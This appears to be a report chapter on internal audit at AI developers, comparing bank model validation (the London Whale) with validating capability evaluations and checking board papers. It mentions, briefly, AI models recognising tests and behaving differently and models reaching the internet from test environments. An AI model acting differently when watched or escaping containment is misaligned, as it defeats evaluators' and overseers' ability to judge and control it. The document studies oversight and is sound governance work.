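On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), internal audit still evaluates whether a bank manages its models rigorously and effectively, and still leaves validating them to others. But the new text covers this in two sentences, which apply only where internal audit "is part of" a bank's model risk management. Under the 2011 text, auditors were expected to check the list of models, the validation records, the limits on use and the reliability of the data.

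The agencies also dropped their advice to review every model at least once a year. They now consider the rigour of a validation more important than where the validators sit in the organisation. The guidance is not enforceable, so a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

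The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, mentions a plan to ask for information about how banks use these technologies. In early November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. One of the framework's 16 components covers internal audit and independent challenge. The OCC suggests basing the strength of controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Newsroom America describes the framework as a resource for examiners, not a new set of expectations for banks.

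The British approach is firmer on some points. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Independent validation is one of its five principles, and a named senior manager must be accountable for how the bank manages model risk. Internal audit assesses whether the whole arrangement works. The British definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, whereas the US definition covers only those that produce quantitative estimates. A language model that writes a credit assessment therefore fits the British definition more easily.

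### The London Whale

Nine months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, introduced a new VaR model in its Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested its spare deposits. A trader in the unit's London office had taken such large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default, that other traders called him the London Whale. Two reports from 2013 explain what went wrong: *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and a report by the bank's own management task force.

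In January 2012, the unit's VaR rose above its limit of $95 million. The bank temporarily allowed more risk, and at the end of the month it switched the unit to the new model. The unit's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, well within the limit. The traders kept buying, and by the end of March the portfolio's face value had roughly tripled in three months, to $157 billion. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

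The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One spreadsheet had an error in the formula that measured how much a rate had changed. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the correct answer was 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The task force concluded that this error probably halved the volatility in the calculation and so lowered the VaR. It could not establish when the error was introduced.

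JPMorgan's validators, the Model Review Group, noticed that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error but approved the model with a plan for the unit to automate the calculation. Neither they nor the unit's risk managers checked whether it had. The validators required only limited back-testing. They also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more accurate, though SR 11-7 recommended testing both versions against actual results before replacing one with the other. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the unit had hurried the review.

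Internal audit found part of the problem. Its report of 30 March 2012 rated the unit's risk and valuation practices as needing improvement and noted that the Model Review Group had not reviewed some of the models the unit used. But the head of the unit had told the traders to stop trading a week earlier, and the bank already held the positions that would lose the money. In its 2013 enforcement action, the OCC listed "inadequate internal audit processes" among the unit's deficiencies, along with inadequate model development and implementation.

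An auditor could have found something more useful in February by asking for the conditions attached to recently approved models and checking whether anyone had met them. This would have taken a day or two and required no knowledge of derivatives. It might still not have prevented the loss, because managers could have ignored an accurate VaR. The unit exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers often raised the limits or ignored the breaches.

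### Replacing the bank's model with a capability evaluation

The closest equivalent of the bank's VaR model at an AI developer is a capability evaluation. A VaR model uses data about a portfolio to estimate possible losses, and the bank compares that estimate with a limit. Similarly, a capability evaluation uses an AI model's answers to estimate what it can do, and the developer compares the result with a threshold in its safety framework. The AI model itself corresponds to the portfolio, since it is what the evaluation measures.

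| Role | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Designs the VaR model | Designs the capability evaluation |
| Validator | Tests whether the VaR model estimates losses well | Tests whether the evaluation reveals what the AI model can do |
| Internal auditor | Checks whether validation is independent, complete and heeded | Checks the same things |

An evaluation of an AI model can go wrong in the same two ways as a bank's model. It might underestimate what the AI can do, or it might be accurate but irrelevant to the decision. For example, a test of how well a chatbot explains hacking is weak evidence of what the same model could do as an agent with hacking tools.

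JPMorgan's change of model also has a close parallel in AI development. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards when an AI model scores 20% or more on a test of dangerous skills. A new AI model scores 24%, but the score drops to 15% when the evaluators replace the test with one they consider more realistic. The new test may well be better, but the company has a strong incentive to believe so. Validators should run both tests on the same AI models and explain the difference before anyone relies on the lower score, and auditors should check that they did.

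To review how a developer validates its evaluations, an auditor could ask:

- Does the company's list of evaluations include every one that has influenced a release, with separate entries for versions that need their own validation?
- Did validators approve each evaluation before the company first relied on it? If not, who knew, and what extra precautions did the company take?
- Would the validators lose money, status or a promotion if they rejected an evaluation?
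- Do they know enough to have designed a similar evaluation themselves?
- What did they test for themselves, and what did they accept from the evaluators' report?
- Did they compare the results with another test of the same skill? If the two agreed, could both share the same flaw?
- Did they consider the decision that the evaluation would support, as well as the evaluation itself?
- When they approved an evaluation on conditions, did anyone check that the company met them?
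- How many evaluations have changed because of a validator's objection, and has the company ever rejected one?
- How often have managers set aside an evaluation's result, and why?
- Did the people who approved the release know about the limitations that the validators had found?
- If an outside firm did the validation, did someone at the company understand it well enough to question it?

A generalist can answer most of these questions from records and interviews. The questions about the validators' knowledge and the similarity of two tests need a specialist. The question about overridden results may need one too, because there can be good technical reasons to override a result. Banks treat frequent overrides as a sign that a model needs revision, but at an AI developer they could also mean that managers dislike the results.

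### Where the comparison is weak

Back-testing is the hardest part of bank validation for AI developers to copy. If a bank's VaR is half what it should be and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about 20% of days instead of 5%. After 60 trading days, validators would expect 3 such losses and see about 12. An AI developer might release one AI model in the same period, and the developer may never learn whether its evaluation was right. If nobody uses the AI model to make a weapon, the evaluators may have judged it correctly, or nobody may have tried.

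After an evaluation, customers and outside researchers sometimes get an AI model to do things that its evaluators could not. A developer could record these discoveries and compare them with the evaluation's predictions. This would reveal evaluations that consistently underestimate AI models, although it would miss abilities that people discover and keep secret. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended similar early indicators for bank models that forecast far ahead, but warned that these do not replace back-testing.

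Banks, like AI developers, have models they cannot properly back-test. International rules for calculating the capital that banks hold against loans aim to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, and no bank has enough years of data to test this. When validators lack data, SR 11-7 advises banks to pay more attention to a model's limitations and to inform senior management fully. The same advice suits AI developers, whose boards should know when a validator has found no fault with an evaluation but cannot confirm its result.

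Banks also have supervisors who can read their internal audit reports and order them to fix problems. This gives managers a reason to take auditors seriously even when the board does not. US developers have no supervisor with comparable powers, and the White House accord is voluntary. Still, supervision did not prevent JPMorgan's losses. *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities*, a review by the US Treasury's inspector general, criticised how the OCC had handled its own concerns about internal audit at the bank's Chief Investment Office. The inspector general believed that a stronger and faster response to weaknesses in internal audit and elsewhere might have limited the losses.

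An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, unlike a VaR model, whose output is the same whether or not a validator is watching. Banks have a similar problem, though, because people react to their models. Traders can choose positions whose risk a model underestimates, and borrowers can learn which answers will get them a loan. But a bank can question its traders and read their emails, while an AI model may give no sign that it has noticed a test. A validation programme copied from a bank would probably not check for this, and an auditor who used only a bank's checklist would not notice the omission.

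Developers can separate builders, validators and auditors now, even without good outcome data. They can also keep a complete list of evaluations, compare old tests with new ones, and check that people meet the conditions of an approval. JPMorgan had plenty of data and still failed at the last two. Developers will usually learn of a bad evaluation later than a bank learns of a bad VaR model, so they should let approvals expire sooner. An evaluation that worked well for one AI model may be too easy for the next, or too easy for it to recognise as a test, so validators should reconsider it before each major release.

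## Checking what the board is told

A validator may object to an evaluation, and an auditor may discover that managers ignored the objection, but usually only the board can overrule the chief executive. Most of what directors know about such disputes comes from papers and presentations that executives prepare. Schuett repeats a common description of internal audit as the board's "eyes and ears". The argument for giving it that role has four premises:

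1. Directors depend on executives for what they know about the company's risks.
2. Executives have reasons to present those risks favourably.
3. Directors cannot check the executives' account themselves.
4. A unit that reports to the directors can check it.

If all four premises are true, a board without such a unit could approve a release because of a wrong report and never find out, but each premise has exceptions.

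Directors depend less on executives for information than the argument suggests, because employees sometimes come to them directly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, wrote the board a memo about Altman in 2023. But directors get such reports only when an employee is willing to take the risk. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

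Executives also have good reasons to be honest. A chief executive who misleads the board may lose the job, and will probably get the blame if a hidden risk turns into a disaster. But a report can become too favourable without anyone lying. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model is probably below the threshold, although the team ran out of time. A manager shortens this to "below the threshold", and in the board paper it becomes "passed". Everyone involved is busy preparing a launch, and nobody has much reason to restore the doubt.

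Directors can check some of what they are told by asking for the documents behind a statement. Helen Toner, one of OpenAI's directors, caught an error that way. But a part-time director can do this for only a handful of statements, not for the 60 or so that a long board paper might contain. Checking some statements also requires expertise. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that Toner and another OpenAI director, Tasha McCauley, were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky the company's models were. The board was deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add.

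An audit unit has more time and better access than directors do, but it cannot help directors who would rather not know. A board that wants a launch to go ahead can appoint a timid chief audit executive or leave awkward subjects out of the audit plan. Such directors may prefer not to have a written finding because it would make it harder to claim later that nobody warned them.

Other directors want to know but cannot weigh a technical finding. They may also get so many reports from different checkers that they suffer what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue". Auditors can help by reporting simple discrepancies, such as a board paper that lists three approvals when there is only one in the records. If the problem is that evaluators gave a model too few attempts, the auditors also have to explain how that could change the decision, and the directors may need their own specialist. The argument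 for these checks is therefore strongest when the facts are simple and the board wants to hear them.

### Tracing a board paper to its evidence

Auditors can start by marking every factual statement in a board paper and picking out those the directors' decision depends on. For each of these, they ask the author for the evidence and trace it back to the original record, because the source for a slide may be a report based on an email, and the email may have been a guess.

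At an hour per statement, checking a paper with 60 statements would take 60 hours, a tenth of the 600 hours allowed for a full engagement in the earlier worked example. Checking one important paper a quarter would use 240 of that unit's 12,000 hours.

Omissions are harder to find because there is no statement to trace. The auditors have to start from records that the paper's author did not choose, such as failed tests, exceptions to the safety framework, the risk team's objections and serious incidents since the last meeting, and check whether the paper mentions each one. No paper can include everything, so a reasonable rule is that an omission matters if a careful director who knew the fact would have asked another question or postponed the vote.

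Executives also make claims in board meetings that don't appear in the board papers. The chief audit executive can attend the safety part of the meeting, or the board's secretary can write down each assurance the directors rely on, so that auditors have a record of the claims to check.

Auditors should show the differences to the paper's author, who may have evidence they missed, and then report to the board. The report should include mistakes the author has since corrected. If auditors quietly fix every draft, the directors won't learn how often the drafts are wrong, and executives may start to rely on auditors as proofreaders.

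### A true statement that misleads

Suppose a developer's directors are about to vote on a release, and read in their board papers that "all required evaluations were completed". The auditors find a finished run for each of the five required evaluations, so the statement is literally true, but the directors would probably draw several wrong conclusions from it.

| What a director would probably assume | What the auditors find in the records |
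|---|---|
| The list of required evaluations is the one the board last saw | Three weeks ago, the head of research moved a sixth evaluation, on whether the model can copy itself to other computers, to a "recommended" list, and nobody ran it |
| Staff tested the version that customers will get | Two evaluations used a version from before the last round of training |
| Each evaluation ran to its planned end | Evaluators stopped the biological-weapons test after two of its five days, and marked it "completed" because the software offered no other choice |
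| The model was clearly below every threshold | The model completed 19 of 100 cyberattack tasks, and the threshold is 20 |

The cyberattack score is not very reassuring, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would complete 19 or fewer of the 100 tasks about 46% of the time.

The auditors could give the directors a better version: "Staff finished the five evaluations now on the required list, but cut one short and ran two on an older version of the model. A sixth came off the list three weeks ago and nobody has run it. The model scored one task below the cyberattack threshold." This is under 50 words, and a director could follow it without technical training. The board might still approve the release, but it would probably ask about the sixth evaluation first.

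None of this proves that anyone meant to mislead the board. Whoever wrote the paper may have copied five green ticks from a dashboard. The auditors should find out what happened, because a confusing dashboard needs a different remedy from a head of research who removes inconvenient tests.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 began when its board dismissed Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). The statement gave no examples. Former directors and executives have since given several, and an audit could have caught some of them much more easily than others.

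The clearest example is about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman assured the directors in winter 2022 that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious changes to the model. TBPN Digest reports that Toner asked for the documentation and that the committee had approved only one. An auditor with access to the committee's records could probably have found this within an hour, without knowing anything about GPT-4. Toner found it without an auditor, so an audit unit would have been most useful for checking the claims she did not think to question.

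Around the same time, Microsoft started testing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the committee's formal approval. According to Hagey, Altman did not tell the board. Auditors would therefore have had no statement to check, and would have needed to compare a list of every place the model was running with the approvals. They could easily have missed a test that Microsoft ran on its own systems.

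South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reports that Toner has also said the directors learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about formal safety processes. Members of the later board replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, to learn how useful its models were. If staff thought of it that way, it might also have been missing from the list of product releases. An auditor who noticed the launch might not have thought it worth reporting to the directors.

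More evidence came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the company's charitable mission. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. An auditor could have checked the claim by asking the lawyers. But Altman made it to Murati, so the auditor would have had to review the release itself, not only the board's papers, to come across it.

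Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, about a similar allegation involving GPT-4 Turbo. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer said that if the allegation was true, a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, because directors who tolerate a false statement about one safety review have little reason to believe later statements about safety.

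Some of the complaints were about what Altman told directors about one another. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that, while negotiating his return, he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. Auditors could not have checked private conversations between directors and should not have tried, but the directors could have checked such claims by phoning one another.

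### A pattern, and Altman's answer

Sutskever's memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told it. One wrong statement may be an honest mistake, so the directors' case depended on how many wrong statements there were and whether they had something in common.

Auditors can count errors to see whether an executive's mistakes tend to be flattering. Suppose they trace 200 statements by several executives and find ten errors in one executive's papers, all of them flattering. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, all ten would be flattering only about one time in 1,000. This result would give the directors a reason to check that executive's papers more closely. It would not prove dishonesty, because people are more likely to recheck a figure that makes them look bad than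 one that makes them look good.

Altman denies the accusation. He testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying there were "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board". Sutskever later said he regretted his part in the dismissal. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and that Musk plans to appeal. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's mission, so the verdict did not settle what Altman had told the board.

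The law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal much earlier, examining 30,000 documents (Fortune, 2024). In the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot tell what the lawyers concluded about the GPT-4 approvals.

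The review concluded that the dismissal was about trust and not safety, which matches what Toner said in December 2023, according to Fortune (2023). This conclusion is also compatible with her later accounts, since directors can lose trust in an executive partly because of what the executive told them about safety.

Internal audit could have helped most by carrying out the inquiry that was missing. Auditors normally collect the records, show managers a draft finding and write down the managers' response. The directors would then have had either documents to show employees and investors, or a reason to reconsider. Even good documents might not have persuaded employees who wanted Altman back. Schuett, writing in 2024 when fewer details were public, found it hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

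### The security warnings

Before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned in writing that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives set the warnings aside to keep releases on time. The employees told The New York Times that no extra security measures followed (29 September 2026, reprinted in Business Standard).

OpenAI employees also told the newspaper that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This comes from a Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). If it is right, Altman could have told the board everything he knew and still left out the warnings. A board therefore needs to check what it hears, even from a chief executive it trusts.

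OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its research.

An auditor could have collected the security warnings that employees sent to executives over six months and checked which of them reached the board, and in what form. If the two emails never reached the board, the auditor could have reported that executives had accepted a serious risk on its behalf. If a board paper had described the tests as monitored, tracing that statement would have shown that OpenAI's monitors did not cover these evaluations. But these checks could have helped Hugging Face only if the auditor had made them before July, rather than when reviewing the papers for a September meeting.

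In other cases, the board seems to have heard the warnings. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites five people who said staff had taken security concerns to top executives and directors. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Staff also complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories.

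A director who heard both sides would not have known whom to believe. Auditors could have settled much of the dispute by counting how many employees could open each of 20 sensitive projects. They could have repeated the count six months later to see whether anything had changed. But if the directors had already believed the staff and decided that speed mattered more, another report might have made no difference.

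### Whistleblowers, directors' questions and external audits

Whistleblowers report what already worries them, whereas auditors also check statements that nobody doubts. An auditor might have checked the GPT-4 approvals even if nobody had complained. But a whistleblower may know about a conversation or a threat that left no record. Schuett suggests that internal audit could receive whistleblowers' reports, though he notes that this is not one of its typical roles.

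Directors can ask their own questions with almost no effort, and Toner's request for documents worked. But a director has to pick the right statement to question, and the answer usually comes from the person who made that statement. Questioning is even harder when that person sits on the committee. Altman announced in 2024 that he would lead OpenAI's new safety committee, and the company replaced him with Kolter a few months later, according to Fortune (2024). Directors who want someone else to check an answer can also pass the question to the auditors.

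External auditors who check what a company tells its customers, investors or the public may never see its board papers. A developer could win its directors' approval to release a model by giving them a misleading summary in May, then publish an accurate report on the model in June. An external audit of the June report would find nothing wrong and would not reveal that the directors had been misled.

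## Relying on external auditors and government evaluators

External auditors rarely see board papers, but they can often run tests that an internal audit unit lacks the skill or time for. In the earlier worked plan, the chief audit executive left out cyberattack evaluations because an outside team had just reviewed them. This was reliance, which means using someone else's work as evidence for one's own conclusion.

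The IIA requires a chief audit executive to coordinate with the other people who give assurance about the company, and to consider relying on their work. Coordination can be as simple as agreeing on dates or reading one another's reports, and doing it poorly wastes people's time. For example, internal auditors and an outside firm might agree to visit the security team in different months, but still each run their own tests. If the internal auditors skip a test because the firm has done it, they are relying on the firm, and if that reliance is misplaced, they can give the board a wrong answer.

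### Mapping who checks what

The IIA suggests drawing up an assurance map, a table of the company's main risks and the people who check each one. In an approach called combined assurance, the chief audit executive uses such a map to plan internal audits around everyone else's work. Here is part of a map for the developer in the worked plan:

| Risk | Risk team | Internal audit | Outside evaluator | Government institute | Result |
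|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation understates a model's hacking skill | Reviews every result | Relies on the outside evaluator | Runs 100 hacking tasks | Runs the same 100 tasks | Duplication |
| Outsiders steal the model weights | Reviews access rules | Audits this year | Tries to break in | Nothing | Covered |
| An update weakens a released model's filters | Reviews new models only | Left out this year | Tests new models only | Tests new models only | Gap |

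The government institute's run adds little because it uses the same 100 tasks, so any flaw in them would mislead both teams. If the institute wrote its own tasks, its run would provide a useful second opinion. Three of the four groups check the filters at some point, so without a map of who checks what and when, it is easy to miss that no one retests them after each significant update. The chief audit executive could close this gap by asking the outside evaluator to do so.

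A map can also make a risk look better covered than it is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) of "abstraction errors", in which readers take auditors' correct findings about one part of a company as true of the whole. For example, an evaluator might test a developer's main product thoroughly but never see a version with weaker safeguards made for one customer. Each entry in the map should therefore record which version was tested, when, and how thoroughly.

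### Conditions for relying on others

Before relying on an outside team, a chief audit executive should check its conflicts of interest, reporting lines and experience. The IIA also expects the executive to consider how carefully the team planned, supervised and documented its work, and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. If the team falls short, the internal auditors can retest its work or do their own. If they rely on the team, they must write down why.

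OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, which creates a conflict of interest. The IIA does not count reviews as independent when two organisations review each other's internal audit units, though it may accept a rotation among three or more. The same reasoning seems to apply to safety tests, because each company knows that the other will soon be evaluating its work. An internal auditor could still rely on a specific bad result, such as a recorded harmful answer, because anyone can check it, but a clean result deserves less weight.

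Financial auditing standards also cover the reverse case, in which an external auditor uses the work of a client's internal auditors. The international standard is ISA 610, and the standard for US listed companies is AS 2605, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under AS 2605, as quoted in *IIA Perspective on AS 2605*, the external auditor assesses the "competence and objectivity" of the internal audit function. Under ISA 610, the external auditor also assesses whether the internal auditors work in a systematic and disciplined way. Under both standards, the external auditor then retests some of the internal auditors' work, and does more of the work directly where it requires a lot of judgement. By the same logic, an external auditor of an AI developer could rely largely on an internal count of the people who can access the model weights, but should form an independent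 view of whether an evaluation was hard enough.

Rechecking part of an evaluation is better at catching carelessness than rare mistakes. If an evaluator wrongly graded ten of a model's 200 answers, an auditor who regrades 20 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one mistake, and one who regrades 50 has about a 95% chance. Regrading would not reveal that the tasks were too easy, so someone with the right expertise also has to read them.

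In *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026), a letter to the PCAOB, the IIA points out that the American standard, AS 2605, is still largely in its 2003 form, whereas ISA 610 was last revised in 2013. The institute wants external auditors to judge internal audit units by IIA standards and to count the IIA's certificate as a sign of competence. The complaint about the standard's age is fair, but the IIA would benefit from the changes it proposes.

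The letter also mentions a drawback of being relied on. In a 2025 study released by KPMG, most respondents said their internal audit teams spent over 60% of their hours on compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial reporting. If the eight-person unit in the worked plan spent 60% of its 12,000 hours that way, it would have 4,800 left for safety, enough for eight audits with nothing in reserve. A newly listed AI developer could easily build an internal audit unit that spends most of its time on financial reporting.

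### Why responsibility stays put

An internal audit unit or external auditor that relies on someone else's work is still responsible for its own conclusion. In its letter, the IIA describes this as "reliance is not delegation".

Suppose the board asks whether the cyberattack evaluations are good enough to support a September release. The outside team has fulfilled its contract, but it tested a version from May and did not know about the September release. Only the chief audit executive knows both what the team tested and what the board wants to know. Without this rule, "the evaluators approved it" would be an acceptable answer, and nobody would have a reason to compare the two.

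A developer that relies on outsiders can also inherit their faults. Anthropic and Meta both used test environments from Irregular, and both companies' models reached the internet from those environments. An internal auditor who relies on an evaluator's results should therefore ask how the evaluator isolates its tests, as well as whether the results are right.

### Four levels of external audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent outsiders use non-public information to check AI developers' safety and security claims, and judge the companies' practices against relevant standards. They sort such audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much a reader can safely conclude from them.

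| Level | Length | Main sources of evidence | What auditors could find | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Internal records, staff interviews, samples of logs, deeper access to models | Careless work; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment |
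| 3. High | Years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Checks of the computing hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

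They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million a year for higher levels. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible with existing technology.

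Most outside assessments at that time did not even reach level 1. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually had the same access as ordinary users, examined models more often than they examined organisations, and seldom repeated their assessments after an update.

In a footnote, they say that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give credible assurance. Internal auditors could still help outsiders a good deal at the two lower levels. At level 1, they could check the company's written statements before the evaluator receives them. At level 2, they could share their list of late approvals and overdue repairs so that the outsiders know where to look. From level 3 upwards, outside auditors have to consider that the company may be hiding something, so they can rely much less on what employees tell them. They could use internal findings as leads but would have to do the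 tests themselves.

Internal auditors could rely on a level 1 finding that a model failed a set of hacking tasks if the evaluator chose the tasks and ran them properly. They should not rely on the parts of the report where the evaluator accepted the company's statements, because they would then be presenting the company's own claims to the board as an outsider's findings.

### METR and other compliance reviews

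METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which rested mainly on the company's answers about a list of assumptions, is an example of this problem. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first level 1 audits. (Three of them work for METR.)

An internal audit unit could have checked some of those answers. METR could have picked the ten assumptions that mattered most, and the auditors could have examined the evidence for each and told METR and the board whether it supported the answer. This would have caught honest mistakes while keeping the material inside the company, but it would not have satisfied anyone who suspected Anthropic of deceiving METR. The auditors could also have used METR's judgements about where the evidence was thin to plan their next audits.

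Gomez and colleagues also describe proposals by Homewood and colleagues for outside reviews of whether a developer complies with its safety framework. The reviewer would do much of the same work as internal audit, so the two would need to divide it. The reviewer could take the release decisions with the most public interest, and internal audit could cover the rest and track whether problems are fixed between reviews. Internal auditors could rely on the reviewer's finding that the company followed its framework, but because a company can comply with a weak framework, they would still have to assess whether the framework itself was good.

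### Government evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two agencies found safety problems that the developers then fixed. For some of these tests, the agencies had access to models' written reasoning and to internal documents, which few private evaluators get.

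Government testers may know things about weapons that a company's staff cannot legally learn, so their findings may be the best evidence available on some risks. But if a government institute tells a developer only that it has no serious concerns, an internal auditor cannot judge the institute's method and has little basis for relying on its conclusion. The auditor should at least find out which version of the model the institute tested, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. Internal audit could also confirm to the institute that the company released the tested version and fixed the problems the institute found.

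The EU's AI Office has a different role because it enforces the EU's AI Act, which lets it request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must already arrange assurance on their risk management, and internal audit reports would be an obvious way to show that they have. The AI Office could use these reports to decide what to examine, but if it accepted them without testing anything, it would be letting the company inspect itself.

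Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, with governments setting minimum standards and supervising the auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models, and that a private system avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. The plan's weakness is that a private auditor may hesitate to upset a paying client. Auditing rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist firm whose only clients were six equally large AI developers would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that such limits may be hard to meet, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit.

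### Auditors who rely on each other

Suppose an outside firm tests who can open a developer's model weights in 2026 and finds no problems. In early 2027 the internal auditors are short of time, so they rely on the firm's report and tell the board that access is well controlled. That autumn the firm returns and relies on the internal auditors' clean report. The board now has three clean reports based on one test. If an administrator gave 40 more people access in January 2027, no auditor has checked that change, because the only test was done in 2026.

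Each party's decision to rely on the other's work might have seemed reasonable, since both are competent and reasonably independent. The mistake was relying on a conclusion without tracing it to a test. Both parties should state in every report who did the underlying test and when, and neither should accept its own earlier work as new evidence. The simplest safeguard is to agree that at least one of them will retest each important control every year.

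The PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* contain a similar rule for a company that changes its financial auditor. The new auditor may read the old one's working papers and use them as part of the evidence about the year's opening balances. But if the new auditor has to re-audit accounts that the old one already audited, the old papers and report are not a sufficient basis for an opinion.

The new auditor must also ask the old one about disagreements with management and the reasons for the change, and should reconsider accepting the job if the company won't let the old auditor answer. AI evaluators could adopt this practice of questioning their predecessors now. A developer that replaced an evaluator after a critical report would then have to let the old evaluator tell the new one why.

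### A regulator who wants the reports

A regulator with access to internal audit reports could learn within a day that a company had postponed the same repair four times. But auditors who expect a regulator to read their reports may write less frankly. Instead of "nobody read the evaluation before the release", they could write "opportunities exist to strengthen pre-release review", and a director might not realise how serious the problem was. Auditors might also deliver their worst findings orally, and staff might stop telling them about problems voluntarily.

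Nobody knows how much this would happen at AI developers. Bank supervisors have long been able to read internal audit reports, and bank auditors still write critical ones. JPMorgan's auditors criticised the London Whale's unit in writing, although too late and too mildly to help.

A regulator could reduce the harm by asking for final findings, ratings and repair dates, but not interview notes or early drafts. It could also treat a company more leniently for a problem that its own auditors found and its managers fixed on time. The leniency should not cover problems that managers knew about and ignored, or a company could protect itself just by recording its problems. If a serious incident later exposed a weakness that the auditors had described vaguely, the regulator should ask who chose the wording.

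Dario Amodei's plan for evaluators inside Anthropic would let them publish their findings, but the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game", and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. Some redaction seems unavoidable, since a full report might explain how to get past a weapons filter. Internal auditors could provide some protection by comparing the full and redacted reports and telling the board about doubtful redactions, though Edwards would presumably want an outsider to do it.

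### A complement or an excuse

Gomez and colleagues, like Schuett, regard internal audit and external review as complements. The worry is that a developer could set up an internal audit unit and then tell evaluators, customers and lawmakers that it already has independent oversight. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX crashes as a warning about companies that certify their own work.

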